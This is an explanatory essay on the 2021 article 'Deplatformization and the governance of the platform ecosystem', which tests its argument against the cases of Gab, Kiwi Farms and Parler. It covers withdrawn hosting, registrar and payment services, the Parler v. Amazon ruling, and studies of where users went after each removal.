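# José van Dijck, Tim de Winkel and Mirko Tobias Schäfer on deplatformization (2021)

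## What the article argues

"Deplatformization and the governance of the platform ecosystem" is a 2021 article in *New Media & Society* by José van Dijck, Tim de Winkel and Mirko Tobias Schäfer, three media scholars based in the Netherlands. It is about large technology companies refusing to serve an entire website or social network, as opposed to banning individual users. The article was prompted by events in January 2021, when Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores after the attack on the US Capitol, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Its main example, though, is Gab, a Twitter-like network launched in 2016 that does little to restrict hate speech.

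Van Dijck is a Distinguished University Professor at Utrecht University and was president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences from 2015 to 2018, according to Internet Policy Review's profile *José van Dijck*. From November 2018, de Winkel and Schäfer led a project in Utrecht that copied the public content of the social network Gab, about 17 million posts and 770,000 profiles, according to *The Gab Project* (2024) by de Winkel, Gorzeman and colleagues. The following account is based on the three authors' other publications and on other scholars' descriptions of the article.

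### Power over what others depend on

The article's theory predates the events of 2021. *Reframing platform power* (van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell, 2019) begins with the European Commission's cases against Google, including one in which it was fined 4.3 billion euros in 2018 for making phone manufacturers pre-install a dozen of its apps. Such cases concern the harm a single company does to consumers or competitors in a particular market. The paper argues that this approach misses a good deal. A child whose school runs on Google's laptops and software is not much of a "consumer". Companies that compete in one market are partners in another; for example, Facebook's apps are among the most downloaded in Apple's store. And some services are no longer ordinary products, because so many other businesses and institutions cannot work without them.

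Van Dijck, de Winkel and Schäfer counted about seventy of what they called infrastructural platform services, including app stores, cloud services, payment systems, search engines and advertising systems. "Infrastructural" describes the role a service plays for others. A small cloud company and a giant one may sell the same thing, but only the giant can cause trouble across the internet by withdrawing it. They called the whole arrangement of interdependent online platforms and services the platform ecosystem. In the West, five American companies dominate it: Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft.

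Parler's case shows what a market-by-market view leaves out. App distribution and cloud hosting are separate markets with different leading firms, and a competition authority would normally examine them separately. Parler needed both services and lost both within days, and neither Apple's share of app distribution nor Amazon's share of cloud hosting measures the combined effect.

In 2019, van Dijck and her co-authors added that governments had no part in designing any of this. In her essay *Governing trust in European platform societies*, van Dijck (2021) observed that technology companies still write their own technical standards, and that app developers must accept app stores' conditions, often without being able to check whether the rules are fair. She drew on the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's idea that platforms increasingly govern people, while the governance of platforms lags behind.

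### Three similar words

Platformization is the process by which platforms become central to economic and social life, and other organisations come to depend on them. In *Platformisation*, Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck (2019) defined it more fully as a process in which the infrastructures, economics and rules of platforms spread into other sectors and people reorganise their cultural habits around platforms. For example, many newsrooms now use social media data to make editorial decisions and plan how they distribute stories.

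Deplatforming means removing a person, group or account from a platform, as Twitter did to Donald Trump in January 2021. People who are removed can open a new account or go elsewhere, and some of those removed from Twitter went to Gab.

Deplatformization targets the platforms that banned users move to. De Winkel and colleagues, citing the 2021 article, define it as a "systemic" effort by the largest technology firms to push "radical and controversial platforms" and their users to the edge of the ecosystem by withholding the basic services these platforms need to stay online. In October 2018, many of Gab's suppliers cut ties with it after a man who had announced his attack there murdered eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh, and the network went offline for about a week.

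Scholars differ slightly on who the targets are. Monaci (2024), who summarises the article in *The Governance of Disinformation*, writes of "radical right-wing platforms". De Winkel's wording is broader and probably the better guide, since he co-wrote the article. The mechanism does not require the target to be on the far right, although nearly all the well-known examples are.

### What a platform needs in order to run

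The owners of a social network buy much of what keeps it running from other firms. The infrastructural services that matter for deplatformization are a narrower group than the seventy on the 2019 list, limited to those a platform needs to operate and reach users. The effect of losing one ranges from inconvenience to shutdown.

A domain registrar registers a site's address, the name people type into a browser. In an article about Gab's troubles, the Columbia Journalism Review compared the system to a phone book, which someone has to organise and publish. A site without a registrar still has all its files, and its servers may still be running, but people can't reach it by typing its name. After the far-right rally in Charlottesville in 2017, the registrar Network Solutions withdrew its services from Stormfront, the oldest white nationalist forum on the internet, according to a research review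 from the Social Science Research Council.

A web host supplies the computers that store a site and send its pages to visitors, so nobody can visit a site without one. A cloud host does the same from large data centres whose capacity many customers share. According to the Cato Institute, Parler's website survived the platform's removal from the app stores and went down only when Amazon withdrew. A platform that loses its host has to find another company willing to take it and move everything there. Monaci describes Parler as "frantically looking" for a new host.

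A less familiar service is protection from distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which someone directs so much traffic at a site, from so many machines, that it can no longer respond to real visitors. Firms such as Cloudflare filter that traffic out. Attackers can buy these attacks from sellers online. *No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of the industry's attempt to suppress a harassment forum, reports that when the FBI took down such sellers, the volume of attacks fell sharply but the market soon recovered. So a widely hated site that loses its protection may stay online only until someone decides to attack it. Cloudflare was among the firms that dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017, and the forum 8chan in August 2019 after a mass shooter posted his manifesto there.

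When a payment processor withdraws its service, the platform still works but loses the income it received from supporters or subscribers through that processor. In 2018, PayPal cut off BitChute, a British video site that attracts people whom YouTube has banned.

Van Dijck, de Winkel and Schäfer call app stores the "ultimate gatekeepers" to the distribution of apps. If Apple and Google both exclude a platform, people can still open its website in a phone's browser, but the platform loses the ordinary route by which new users find and install an app. This is a serious handicap for a social network trying to grow.

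*No Easy Way Out* also lists lower-level dependencies: certificate authorities, which vouch for a site's identity to browsers, and the network operators that carry its traffic.

Alt-tech refers to platforms and service providers that cater to users and communities removed from mainstream services, mostly on the far right. According to the Social Science Research Council review, these platforms do moderate content, although they are often described as unmoderated. The review says that every platform removes content that threatens its profits, and that alt-tech platforms differ in advertising their decision to leave hate speech alone. Replatformization, a term Van Schenck (2024) introduced in *Replatformization*, is a platform's effort to rebuild itself with substitute or self-owned services after being cut off. In *Replatformization and the expansion of the alt-tech ecosystem on kiwi farms*,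 Van Schenck (2026) stresses that this takes money, labour and persuasion as well as technical skill.

### The argument, step by step

Van Dijck, de Winkel and Schäfer state their reasoning most concisely in a handbook chapter, *Deplatforming and deplatformization as governance strategies* (2024). They argue that technology companies want to keep the ecosystem "clean of toxic content" and can remove a platform that will not remove such content itself.

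Deplatformization does not require companies to conspire. Van Dijck had already described a similar pattern in a 2019 article with Nieborg and Poell, using the case of Infowars, the outlet of the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. In the summer of 2018 Apple removed its podcasts, Google closed its YouTube channel, Facebook took down four of its pages, and other services followed. Van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell called this effort "concerted—even if not orchestrated". Each company enforced its own terms of service, but Jones lost most of his outlets at about the same time. This was deplatforming, because Infowars was a publisher using other companies' platforms. Deplatformization is "systemic" because the same pattern occurs one level down, among hosts and registrars.

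The second step in the argument is to call this governance. One would expect a legislature or a court to decide which social networks the public can reach, but Amazon and GoDaddy make that decision without a mandate because no one else does. Hill (2023), who studied the removal of 8chan in *'Definitely not in the business of wanting to be associated'*, found that gaps in regulation, including the breadth of American free speech law, had made the companies the relevant authority in place of any legal process. PayPal, for example, suspended dozens of hate sites after Charlottesville. In 2018 it used the same policy to suspend anti-fascist groups and, according to the Social Science Research Council review, cited no specific incident when journalists pressed it.

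The 2019 article contains the best reply to the obvious objection that any business may turn away a customer without becoming a government. The reply is that customers can come to depend on a service. Refusing to provide an optional service is a commercial decision, but refusing to provide what the article calls a hard-to-avoid necessity has public consequences, and societies usually attach obligations to such services, as they do with water and sewers. Much therefore depends on whether an excluded platform can find substitutes, and at what cost.

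Third, exclusion strengthens the companies that do it. Van Dijck, de Winkel and Schäfer describe companies "consolidating their power as designers, operators and governors" of the ecosystem. As designers, the companies set the technical standards; as operators, they run the services; and as governors, they decide who may use them. A firm with all three roles can turn its terms of service into conditions for being online. Amazon justified dropping Parler by citing Parler's refusal to curb violent content. Other social networks on Amazon's servers could conclude that their own moderation now had to satisfy Amazon too.

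This is the most contestable part of the argument, and other scholars disagree about it. Monaci goes further than van Dijck, de Winkel and Schäfer. She thinks that keeping the public sphere clean is a minor goal for the big companies, and that their main goal is to stop potential competitors from accumulating data about users. Hill, who studied 8chan, finds that the firms that dropped the forum gave in to a public campaign, and she takes this as a sign of openness to outside pressure "rather than hegemonic control". Monaci largely infers motive from effect, and it is hard to believe that Amazon feared Parler as a rival in the data business. Hill's evidence is more direct, but it comes from one case. Both accounts are compatible with the weaker claim that the companies end up with more authority whatever they intended, since even a firm that gives in reluctantly shows that the decision is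 its to make.

The remaining question is who should be responsible for cleaning up the ecosystem: corporations, states, civil society, or several of them acting together. Someone can think Gab's suppliers were right to leave after Pittsburgh and still object that they alone made the decision.

Talk of "cleaning" and toxicity makes a company's decision about a customer sound like hygiene, but the article's argument depends on seeing that decision as an exercise of power. Van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell admitted the same problem with "ecosystem" in 2019, calling it a vague metaphor that tends to make social arrangements look natural.

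### Later versions

In a 2022 interview, *Deplatformization, platform governance and global geopolitics*, van Dijck repeated the distinction between the three words and presented deplatformization as evidence of hierarchy: some platforms can push others to the edge. She also took a clearer position on the remedy, arguing from a European perspective that public values and public institutions should play a more active role in governing platforms. The war in Ukraine had by then given her a further reason, since it showed how dependence on American platforms can make other countries vulnerable. Her idea of a public role includes building platforms as well as regulating them. In *The Netherlands' most important sociologist is building the other DPI* (2023), an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, she discussed PubHubs, an attempt at a decentralised, privacy-focused social network for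 Dutch public institutions.

Van Dijck has since helped to complicate the picture of a few all-powerful companies. In their *Introduction to the special issue on Locating and theorising platform power*, she, Nieborg, Poell and colleagues warn against "one-sided, monolithic understandings" of platform power. They treat power as arising from unequal relations between particular platforms and those who depend on them. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how powerful "Big Tech" is in general, and one has to ask instead what Gab needed from GoDaddy and whether any other company would sell it.

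The 2024 chapter keeps the core of the 2021 argument and explicitly treats deplatformization as a strategy of internet governance. Its authors say they identify several ways of carrying it out. Monaci separately groups such methods into blocking distribution, cutting off money and disabling technical services. De Winkel continues to use the concept in *A view from the fringes* (2026), a study of how Gab sustains itself. The 2024 chapter also emphasizes that Gab survived its exclusion and then tried to build an alternative at the edge of the mainstream ecosystem, which complicates any account of the companies' power.

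## Gab and Kiwi Farms: platforms that rebuilt after being cut off

Gab eventually found a substitute for nearly every service it lost, though some worked badly and one lasted about two months. Its trouble with suppliers began more than a year before the Pittsburgh shooting.

Gab started operating in August 2016, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *How Gab Has Raised Millions Thanks to This Crowdfunding Company* (2019). The Cato Institute gives 2017, perhaps because Gab opened registration to everyone that May. Cato also dates the shooting to October 2017, but it happened in October 2018.

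### Out of the app stores

Apple rejected Gab's app twice, first over pornography on the network and then, after Gab blocked pornography by default, for hate speech, according to Techdirt's *Alt-Right Twitter App Developers Sue Google After Gab.Ai App Is Kicked Out* (2017). Google approved the Android version in May 2017, according to Gab's legal complaint, as summarised in MarTech's *Gab.ai sues Google after removal from Play store for hate-speech violations*. Google removed the app that August, days after the Charlottesville rally, but the Associated Press (2017) noted that people could still reach Gab on the web.

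Gab raised $1 million through crowdfunding in the same week. Fortune (2017) reported that it had 225,000 registered users, while Twitter had 328 million monthly users. This comparison overstates Gab's relative size, because many people who register with a social network never come back.

In September Gab sued Google for abusing its market power. It later dropped the case so that it could resubmit its app, according to Law360's *Gab Drops Google Antitrust Suit For App Store Resubmission*, but the app did not return permanently. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists Gab's apps as banned from both Apple's and Google's stores. Apple carries a separate assistant app from Gab's parent company, Gab AI, so it objects to the social network rather than the company.

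Other suppliers changed what Gab published without cutting it off. In 2017, according to the Cato Institute, Gab gave in to its registrar over a white nationalist's antisemitic threats. In August 2018, two more antisemitic posts were removed after Microsoft, then Gab's host, threatened to suspend the site. These episodes are good evidence for the claim that infrastructure companies govern speech, because Gab advertised its refusal to police hate speech but still removed some when a supplier insisted.

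### The week after Pittsburgh

After the shooting at Pittsburgh's Tree of Life synagogue on 27 October 2018, GoDaddy, Gab's registrar, gave the network 24 hours to move its domain elsewhere. A GoDaddy spokesman told Reuters that Gab hosted content that "promotes and encourages violence against people" (Hunnicutt and Dave, 2018). Gab's web host Joyent, the storage company Backblaze, and the payment processors PayPal and Stripe also withdrew their services.

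PayPal said it had already started cancelling Gab's account before the murders that Saturday, according to NBC Bay Area.

Gab went down on the night of Sunday 28 October and returned on Sunday 4 November. Reports of the outage's length vary between six days and a week. Gab came back because the registrar Epik had agreed to take its domain. Morris (2018), in *Gab, Social Network and Lightning Rod for Controversy, Is Back Online*, dates that decision to Saturday 3 November.

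### Gab's substitutes

Rob Monster founded Epik in 2009 near Seattle. By the company's own account, most of its customers were people like plumbers and dentists, but it became the registrar that far-right sites turned to when others refused them. Epik did not accept all of them, however. Fortune (2021) reports that it refused the Daily Stormer and banned 8chan almost as soon as the forum registered.

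Taking on Gab as a customer brought Epik business and trouble. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, the video site BitChute started moving its domains to Epik, and told its users that its existing provider had given it no problems. Pennsylvania's attorney general demanded that Epik provide "any and all documents" relating to Gab, as described in UNC School of Law's *PA Attorney General Subpoenas Alt-Right Friendly Social Media Site's Newest Domain Provider*. The Cato Institute considered that investigation legally dubious, and warned in 2021 that pressure once spread over many companies would now fall on Epik alone.

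Gab had therefore replaced one dependency with another, and its new supplier, Epik, was not especially loyal. In March 2019 Epik said that registering a domain did not mean endorsing its content. By 2024 the company was denouncing Gab, according to the Social Science Research Council review.

Hosting was easier to replace. Sibyl Systems took over the hosting, and in early 2019 it charged Gab $1,175 a month, a small sum for a network claiming hundreds of thousands of users.

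Payments were much harder. Dougherty and Hayden (2019), in *Gab Moves to Withdraw SEC Filing Amid Growing Financial Challenges*, call card processing critical to Gab's business model, because the network sold subscriptions. After PayPal and Stripe left, subscribers had to pay in cryptocurrency or post a cheque. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase then closed Gab's account, and Gab had to find another exchange. In January 2019 it began taking cards again through an obscure firm, 2nd Amendment Processing. Two months later the firm had disappeared from the site without explanation, and Gab was back to cheques and cryptocurrency. It has since built its own payment service.

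In July 2019 Gab tried to get around the app stores by rebuilding its network on a modified copy of Mastodon, free software that lets independently run social networks exchange posts. People can read Mastodon networks through many apps, so Apple and Google would have had to block popular apps made by other developers to keep Gab off phones. But most other Mastodon networks cut their connections with Gab. Most of Gab's users kept using a browser, according to the Cato Institute, and in mid-2020 Gab gave up on connecting to other networks.

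### What keeps Gab going

Gab was already losing money before Pittsburgh, so its exclusion does not fully explain its weak finances. The Southern Poverty Law Center put Gab's losses at more than $350,000 between August 2016 and June 2018. Gab's long-term plan was to raise hundreds of millions of dollars by selling shares to the public, but it withdrew its request to do so in March 2019. Dougherty and Hayden describe the withdrawal as a major change of strategy.

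The company is still small. Gab AI's *Form C-AR* (2026), an annual filing with the US securities regulator, reports 2025 revenue of about $1.73 million, down 10 percent from 2024, along with a net loss of $73,094 and five employees. These figures cover everything the company sells, so the social network's own income could be quite different.

In *A view from the fringes*, published in February 2026, Sofie de Wilde de Ligny and de Winkel traced the technology and organisations that Gab runs on and examined how it creates value without much advertising. Mainstream social networks collect data about their users and sell advertisers access to them. The researchers found that Gab instead relies mainly on support from its community, which it wins by presenting itself as an opponent of the large technology companies. Exclusion reinforced this model, because each company that refused to serve Gab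 gave it another grievance to show its supporters.

That account is an interpretation of how Gab is built and presents itself, and it does not measure how much money the story of opposition brings in. Other qualitative research is consistent with it. Jasser, McSwiney and colleagues (2021), in *'Welcome to #GabFam'*, found that fear of persecution by "Big Tech" united far-right users who otherwise held varied views. *Mind the Gab*, a study of the company's rhetoric, identifies independence from advertisers and other platforms as its main appeal.

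The evidence on reach is firmer, at least for one group of users. When de Winkel and colleagues copied Gab's public content, they found 29,412 accounts whose owners said Twitter had banned them. About 37 percent of these accounts showed no public activity after their first week, and only 12 percent (3,452) were still active at the time of the copy. Of those still active, 398 had joined a cluster of users that the researchers identified as neo-Nazi. These figures don't show how many people would have stayed if Gab had been in the app stores, because there is no such version of Gab for comparison.

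### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms allows a much better measurement because researchers had been collecting its posts for years before companies acted against it. Members of the forum pick people to mock and harass, often transgender or disabled people, and publish their private details. Some targets have killed themselves.

Kiwi Farms kept growing even though it had been losing suppliers for years. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard all banned it in 2016, and hundreds of small hosting providers turned it away between 2014 and 2019. In 2021 its registrar gave it 14 days to leave.

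In August 2022 someone on Kiwi Farms sent police a false report that a Canadian transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum, which it protected from denial-of-service attacks. Cloudflare at first refused, saying it should act on court orders, not popular opinion. Three days later, on 3 September, it dropped the forum, citing an "immediate threat to human life" and saying that the police were moving too slowly. Two replacement protection services stopped serving the forum within a fortnight. From October several large network operators also refused at times to carry its traffic.

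*No Easy Way Out*, by Anh Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson of the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh, examined what happened to Kiwi Farms after Cloudflare's decision. Their data covered the forum's full history to the end of 2022, about 10.1 million posts by 59,000 active users. They added messages from its channels on the messaging app Telegram, posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm, and estimates of traffic to six of Kiwi Farms' web addresses. They compared daily activity before and after the decision, using data from July to December 2022.

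Being cut off initially drew attention to the forum, as searches for it rose sevenfold and visits briefly doubled. Activity then fell to zero for a week in September, recovered, and did so again for a week in late October. From 30 October the forum was mostly stable, but with about half its earlier posts, active users and traffic.

The drop was far outside the usual daily variation. The study's effect size for posts was −0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that a random day after Cloudflare's decision would have fewer posts than a random day before it about nineteen times in twenty. But the later period includes the two silent weeks. Activity on Lolcow Farm did not change significantly, which makes it unlikely that people were just losing interest in such forums and suggests that few Kiwi Farms users moved there.

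The campaign was meant to protect people from determined harassers, but it was much better at removing casual users. About 87 percent of casual users left, while half of the core members stayed. These core members were the 9 percent of users who had written 80 percent of the posts. Nearly 1,500 newcomers also joined.

The halving may not have lasted, either. Vu and colleagues mention that the forum returned to its earlier level of activity at some point after their main study period. Then, between May and July 2023, it moved mostly to the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. The researchers also had no data on offline harassment, so they could not tell whether the disruption made anyone safer. This is a serious gap, since Cloudflare acted because of the threat to people's safety.

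They nevertheless argue that this may be the best result to expect from such an effort. A regulator would need a court order against each company in turn, and the time between moves would grow from hours to months. This prediction is awkward for those who want courts to take over these decisions from companies, as Cloudflare said it did.

### Replatformization

The owner of Kiwi Farms restored the forum by moving it to a hosting company he had founded and developing his own protection against attacks. Van Schenck studied this effort from 2013 to 2025, treats it as an example of replatformization, and identifies three general characteristics of the process.

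Rebuilding takes more than technical skill, and the Cambridge and Edinburgh data on Kiwi Farms support this. During the 2022 disruption, the forum's operators posted 107 announcements on Telegram, mostly telling users where to find the site and how they were repairing it. People who had moved to Telegram returned quickly once the forum was back.

Van Schenck also argues that rebuilding intensifies a platform's founding values, which for alt-tech means a "deeper descent into reactionary vitriol". The evidence is mixed. Vu and colleagues scored posts with an automated toxicity tool and found that established members became more toxic for a few days and then returned to normal. Newcomers were much more toxic at first but fell to the same level as other members within weeks. Van Schenck covers a far longer period, however, and the values a platform promotes can become more extreme without the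 average post getting worse. According to de Winkel and colleagues, Gab first described itself as a home for people banned elsewhere and later as a Christian nationalist platform. This fits Van Schenck's claim better, but the order of events does not show that exclusion caused the change.

Van Schenck finds that rebuilding efforts grow after each exclusion. Kiwi Farms is a clear case, since its owner took over protection and hosting as outside firms withdrew them. The effect of exclusion is harder to separate from Gab's existing ambitions, because Gab was already urging sympathisers to "start building" on 10 August 2017, about a week before Google removed its app.

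Gab and Kiwi Farms are also a skewed sample, because they are well known partly for having survived, and researchers can't study replatformization on a site that never recovers. The Daily Stormer came back online but lost over half of its traffic, according to the Social Science Research Council review. I am therefore wary of concluding from these two platforms that exclusion usually fails.

The cases support the 2021 argument that infrastructure companies have real power over a platform. They can take it offline within days and drive away much of its audience, at least for a time. Exclusion also plausibly raises a platform's costs, given Gab's difficulties with payments, although nobody has published a full account of what either platform spent on rebuilding.

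But infrastructure companies lose power over a platform as it starts to supply its own services. Cloudflare could respond to a public campaign against Kiwi Farms, whereas complaints to the forum's current hosting company go to the forum's owner. Van Schenck adds that alt-tech platforms present themselves as an alternative to the market but follow the same model, in which whoever owns the infrastructure makes the rules.

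Both platforms still depend on some outside suppliers. In an earlier thesis, *An analysis of how fringe platform Gab.com relates to the process of platformization* (2022), De Wilde de Ligny concluded that Gab remains part of the same ecosystem even though it wants to leave. Kiwi Farms still needs other companies to carry its traffic, and on the dark web it used certificates from Harica, a Greek certificate authority. In May 2023 Harica announced that it would revoke them because of concerns about harassment and suicides. Its staff then received threats, as well as one polite message pointing out that only one other authority issued such certificates. Harica postponed the decision the next day.

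## The Trump ban and the removal of Parler

Parler lost its suppliers faster than Gab or Kiwi Farms did, and at the height of its popularity. It launched in 2018 as a conservative rival to Twitter and aimed to keep removals of users and posts "to the absolute minimum". By January 2021 it claimed to have 15 million accounts.

On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol, hoping to overturn his election defeat. Twitter permanently banned Trump two days later. Google removed Parler's app from its store the same day, saying that the network's weak moderation threatened public safety. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a plan for better moderation and removed the app on 9 January. Amazon announced that day that it would suspend Parler's hosting, and the network went offline during the night of 10 January.

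The ban on Trump had added to Parler's troubles. Many people expected him to move there, and Parler reported that installations of its app rose by 355 percent. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) states that Parler blamed this rush for a backlog of 26,000 posts that, by its own admission, "potentially encouraged violence". Parler told Amazon that volunteers would deal with violent posts. According to NPR's *Parler files lawsuit against Amazon, seeking to restore web service* (2021), Amazon replied that this would not work because such posts were increasing too quickly.

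Parler also lost smaller suppliers. When the communications company Twilio ended its service, Parler could no longer run its two-step login checks. John Matze, Parler's co-founder and chief executive, said its email providers and even its lawyers dropped it on the same day.

### Removing a person and removing a platform

Twitter's ban on Trump was an example of deplatforming. Twitter banned one person because of his posts, and he was still free to speak elsewhere. He later started his own network, Truth Social, which opened in February 2022.

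The removal of Parler affected everyone who used it, whatever they had posted. Before the shutdown, Aliapoulios, Bevensee and colleagues collected 183 million posts and comments by about 4 million users, which they describe in *An Early Look at the Parler Online Social Network* (2021). The backlog of 26,000 is tiny by comparison, but it includes only posts that Parler had not yet dealt with, not every violent post on the network. When Parler came back, its users' old posts were gone.

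A web host cannot moderate content as precisely as a social network can. Twitter can delete one post or close one account. Amazon could complain to Parler about particular posts, which it says it did repeatedly, but its main sanction was to stop hosting the site. Parler could have removed the violent posts and left the rest, so it shares the blame for what its other users lost.

One company could reverse the ban on Trump on its own. Yemi (2026) mentions in *Trump's Truth Social hits rock bottom as users flee and stock crashes* that Elon Musk brought Trump back after buying Twitter. Musk later renamed the network X. Trump has still mostly stayed on Truth Social, which averaged 260,000 daily users in September 2026, while X has about 250 million.

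Parler's return depended on separate decisions by several companies. Epik, which was also Gab's registrar, took over Parler's domain on 10 January, and SkySilk, a small Los Angeles company, was hosting the network when it reopened in mid-February. Apple rejected the app that month but accepted a modified version in May. Parler's interim chief executive said that posts missing from the iPhone app would still be available on the web and on Android, according to The Verge's *Parler returns to Apple App Store with some content excluded* (2021). In effect, Apple had set stricter rules for iPhone users than Parler wanted for its whole network. Google let the app back in September 2022, after Parler reportedly agreed to moderate what the Android version showed.

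A media company bought Parler in April 2023, closed it the same day and sold it that December. Fortune (2023) reported that the new owners planned to use a private cloud instead of Amazon's. Apple let the app back into its store in March 2024, according to 9to5Mac (2024). It is unclear whether Parler still operates. Law360's *Parler Backers Hijacked Social Media Co. From CEO, Jury Told*, about a trial in 2026, calls the app defunct, but other descriptions from that year list the network as online.

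The trial was about who owned Parler, not about its removal. The board had dismissed Matze in late January 2021, while the network was still offline. In October 2026 a Nevada jury awarded him nearly $11.1 million for the stake he lost, according to Law360's *Parler Ex-CEO Wins $11M Over Ouster From Social Media Site*. Disputes among Parler's owners may therefore have contributed to its decline, along with its exclusion.

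### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

Parler sued Amazon's cloud company on 11 January and asked the court to restore its hosting immediately. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January, without deciding who would eventually win the case. To get this kind of early order, called a preliminary injunction, a company must normally show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. Parler did not claim that Amazon had violated its First Amendment rights, which protect people against the government, not private companies.

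Parler claimed that Amazon had violated antitrust law by conspiring with Twitter to weaken a competitor. It argued mainly that Amazon had dropped Parler and kept Twitter, although users of both networks posted similar content. But Amazon didn't yet host Twitter's main service. The two companies had announced a deal for that in December 2020, but it had not taken effect. An Amazon executive also swore to knowing of no discussions between Amazon and Twitter about any action against Parler. Rothstein called Parler's evidence "dwindlingly slight" and said the company had submitted nothing to show that Amazon and Twitter had acted together.

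The contract claim depended on two neighbouring clauses. The first allowed either side to end the agreement if the other committed a serious breach and did not fix it within 30 days. The second allowed Amazon to end the agreement immediately if it had grounds to suspend the customer, which included any breach. Parler relied on the first clause. It did not deny that posts on its network broke Amazon's rules, so Rothstein found that Parler would probably lose the claim.

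Parler also accused Amazon of deliberately interfering with its business. Under Washington state law, it had to show that Amazon had an improper purpose or used improper means. Exercising one's legal rights in good faith is not improper, and Rothstein saw only speculation that Amazon had acted otherwise.

She acknowledged that Parler's losses might be irreparable, since it said it faced "extinction", but Parler had conceded that money could make up for much of the harm. She also rejected any suggestion that the public interest required Amazon to host "incendiary speech", particularly so soon after the riot.

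Parler withdrew this lawsuit on 2 March and filed a new one in a Washington state court the next day, according to JURIST's *Parler files new suit against Amazon after withdrawing previous suit* (2021). Rothstein therefore never gave a final ruling on the alleged conspiracy.

### Acting alike without agreeing

The concept of deplatformization implies a "systemic" effort. Parler went further and called its removal "a coordinated attack by the tech giants". Rothstein's findings undercut that accusation against Amazon and Twitter. She did not consider whether Apple and Google had coordinated, because Parler had not sued them.

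Companies can act in parallel without agreeing to. Rothstein cited a Supreme Court decision that an antitrust case needs more than parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy. In January 2021 Apple, Google and Amazon were all responding to the same riot and to pressure from activists and technology workers, which is enough to explain why they made similar decisions within two days.

What happened after Amazon left is better evidence of a systemic effect. Rosenblatt (2021) reports in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* that Parler told the court it had tried six other potential providers and that Amazon's decision had scared them all off. If that is true, Amazon's refusal made other companies more likely to refuse, without any agreement between them. Parler had an obvious reason to exaggerate its isolation, and SkySilk did take it on within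 weeks. Still, although Amazon could take Parler offline by itself, Parler would have come back much sooner if other hosts had been willing to serve it.

The word "systemic" becomes less useful if it requires neither an agreement nor a shared plan, because almost any series of similar decisions would qualify. "Effort" is harder to defend because it suggests a common purpose, and the court record contains no evidence of one. The Parler case supports a claim about the combined effect of the companies' decisions much better than a claim about a shared aim.

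In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the two contributors disagree about whether such power is a problem, though both thought Parler had a weak case. Goldman's co-blogger Venkat, who wrote the main post, found the contract ruling unfair because a 30-day notice period means little if Amazon can avoid it by pointing to a breach. He doubted that Amazon treated all its customers alike and thought that the news and concern for its public image had influenced its decision. He wrote that losing the major companies makes it much harder to reach the public, although Parler was not the best example for that argument.

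Goldman, a law professor, understood these concerns but did not share them. He pointed out that Amazon knew people were using Parler to incite violence. Section 230, the American law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, would not protect Amazon from federal criminal prosecution. Politicians and the public might also blame the company for doing nothing. Goldman also thought Parler had made a bad business decision by relying on a single supplier for an essential service.

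Goldman is persuasive about Amazon's risks, but less so about Parler's choice of supplier. A second hosting contract would have helped only if that host had been willing to keep Parler, and Parler said that six providers were unwilling to take it on. His advice doesn't help with iPhone apps, because Apple ran the only official store for them in 2021. Goldman also suggested that Amazon might have been passing on rules from its own internet access providers. If so, even Amazon was not entirely free to choose its customers, which fits the 2021 article's account of layered dependence.

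### Where Parler's users went

Before the shutdown, about 2.3 million people used Parler each day. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) examined where these users went. In the title, "deplatforming" includes the removal of a whole platform. They used data from Nielsen, which pays people to let it track their media use. Its panels covered 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users in the United States.

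While Parler was offline, a larger share of the panel visited fringe social networks each day than before, and Gab and the video site Rumble were among those that gained. This could mean that the shutdown backfired, but the Capitol attack had also drawn attention to such sites, and some of the new visitors may never have used Parler.

The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group over the same period. The affected group consisted of 135 desktop and 209 mobile users who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020. The comparison group consisted of 265 desktop and 387 mobile users who had spent more than three minutes on other fringe networks that month but less than three on Parler. The researchers matched the groups on demographics and earlier activity. They then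 compared the chance that a person visited a particular set of sites on a given day in December with the same chance between 11 January and 25 February 2021.

The estimate is one change minus another:

effect = (Parler users after − Parler users before) − (comparison users after − comparison users before)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the daily chance of visiting other fringe networks rose from 20 to 35 percent among Parler users and from 20 to 24 percent in the comparison group. News about the riot might explain 4 percentage points of the rise in each group. The remaining 11 points among Parler users would be the estimated effect of the shutdown.

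The shutdown reduced the daily chance of visiting Parler by 7.4 percentage points on desktop and 17.6 on mobile. It raised the chance of visiting other fringe networks by 10.9 points on desktop and 15.9 on mobile. The chance of visiting any fringe network, including Parler, did not change significantly. These estimates are imprecise. The desktop increase, for example, could plausibly have been about 6 to 16 points, and a modest change in total use could have gone undetected.

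The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if Parler had stayed online. Their activity followed parallel trends in December, which makes this more believable. But Twitter banned Trump and many other accounts just before Parler went down. If those bans pushed Parler users towards Gab more than they pushed the comparison group, the estimate includes some of the bans' effect. The researchers also treat Parler as offline until 25 February, although existing users could return from mid-February.

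The result concerns one isolated removal during exceptional unrest. Parler's users had several similar networks to go to, whereas Kiwi Farms' main rival saw no significant change in activity when Kiwi Farms was disrupted. The study also measures use rather than harm. Someone who opened Telegram every day could have been reading extremist channels or writing to relatives.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that acting against several fringe platforms at once might work better. This would require much more coordination than anyone has shown there was in Parler's case, and it would give the companies even more power over what stays online.

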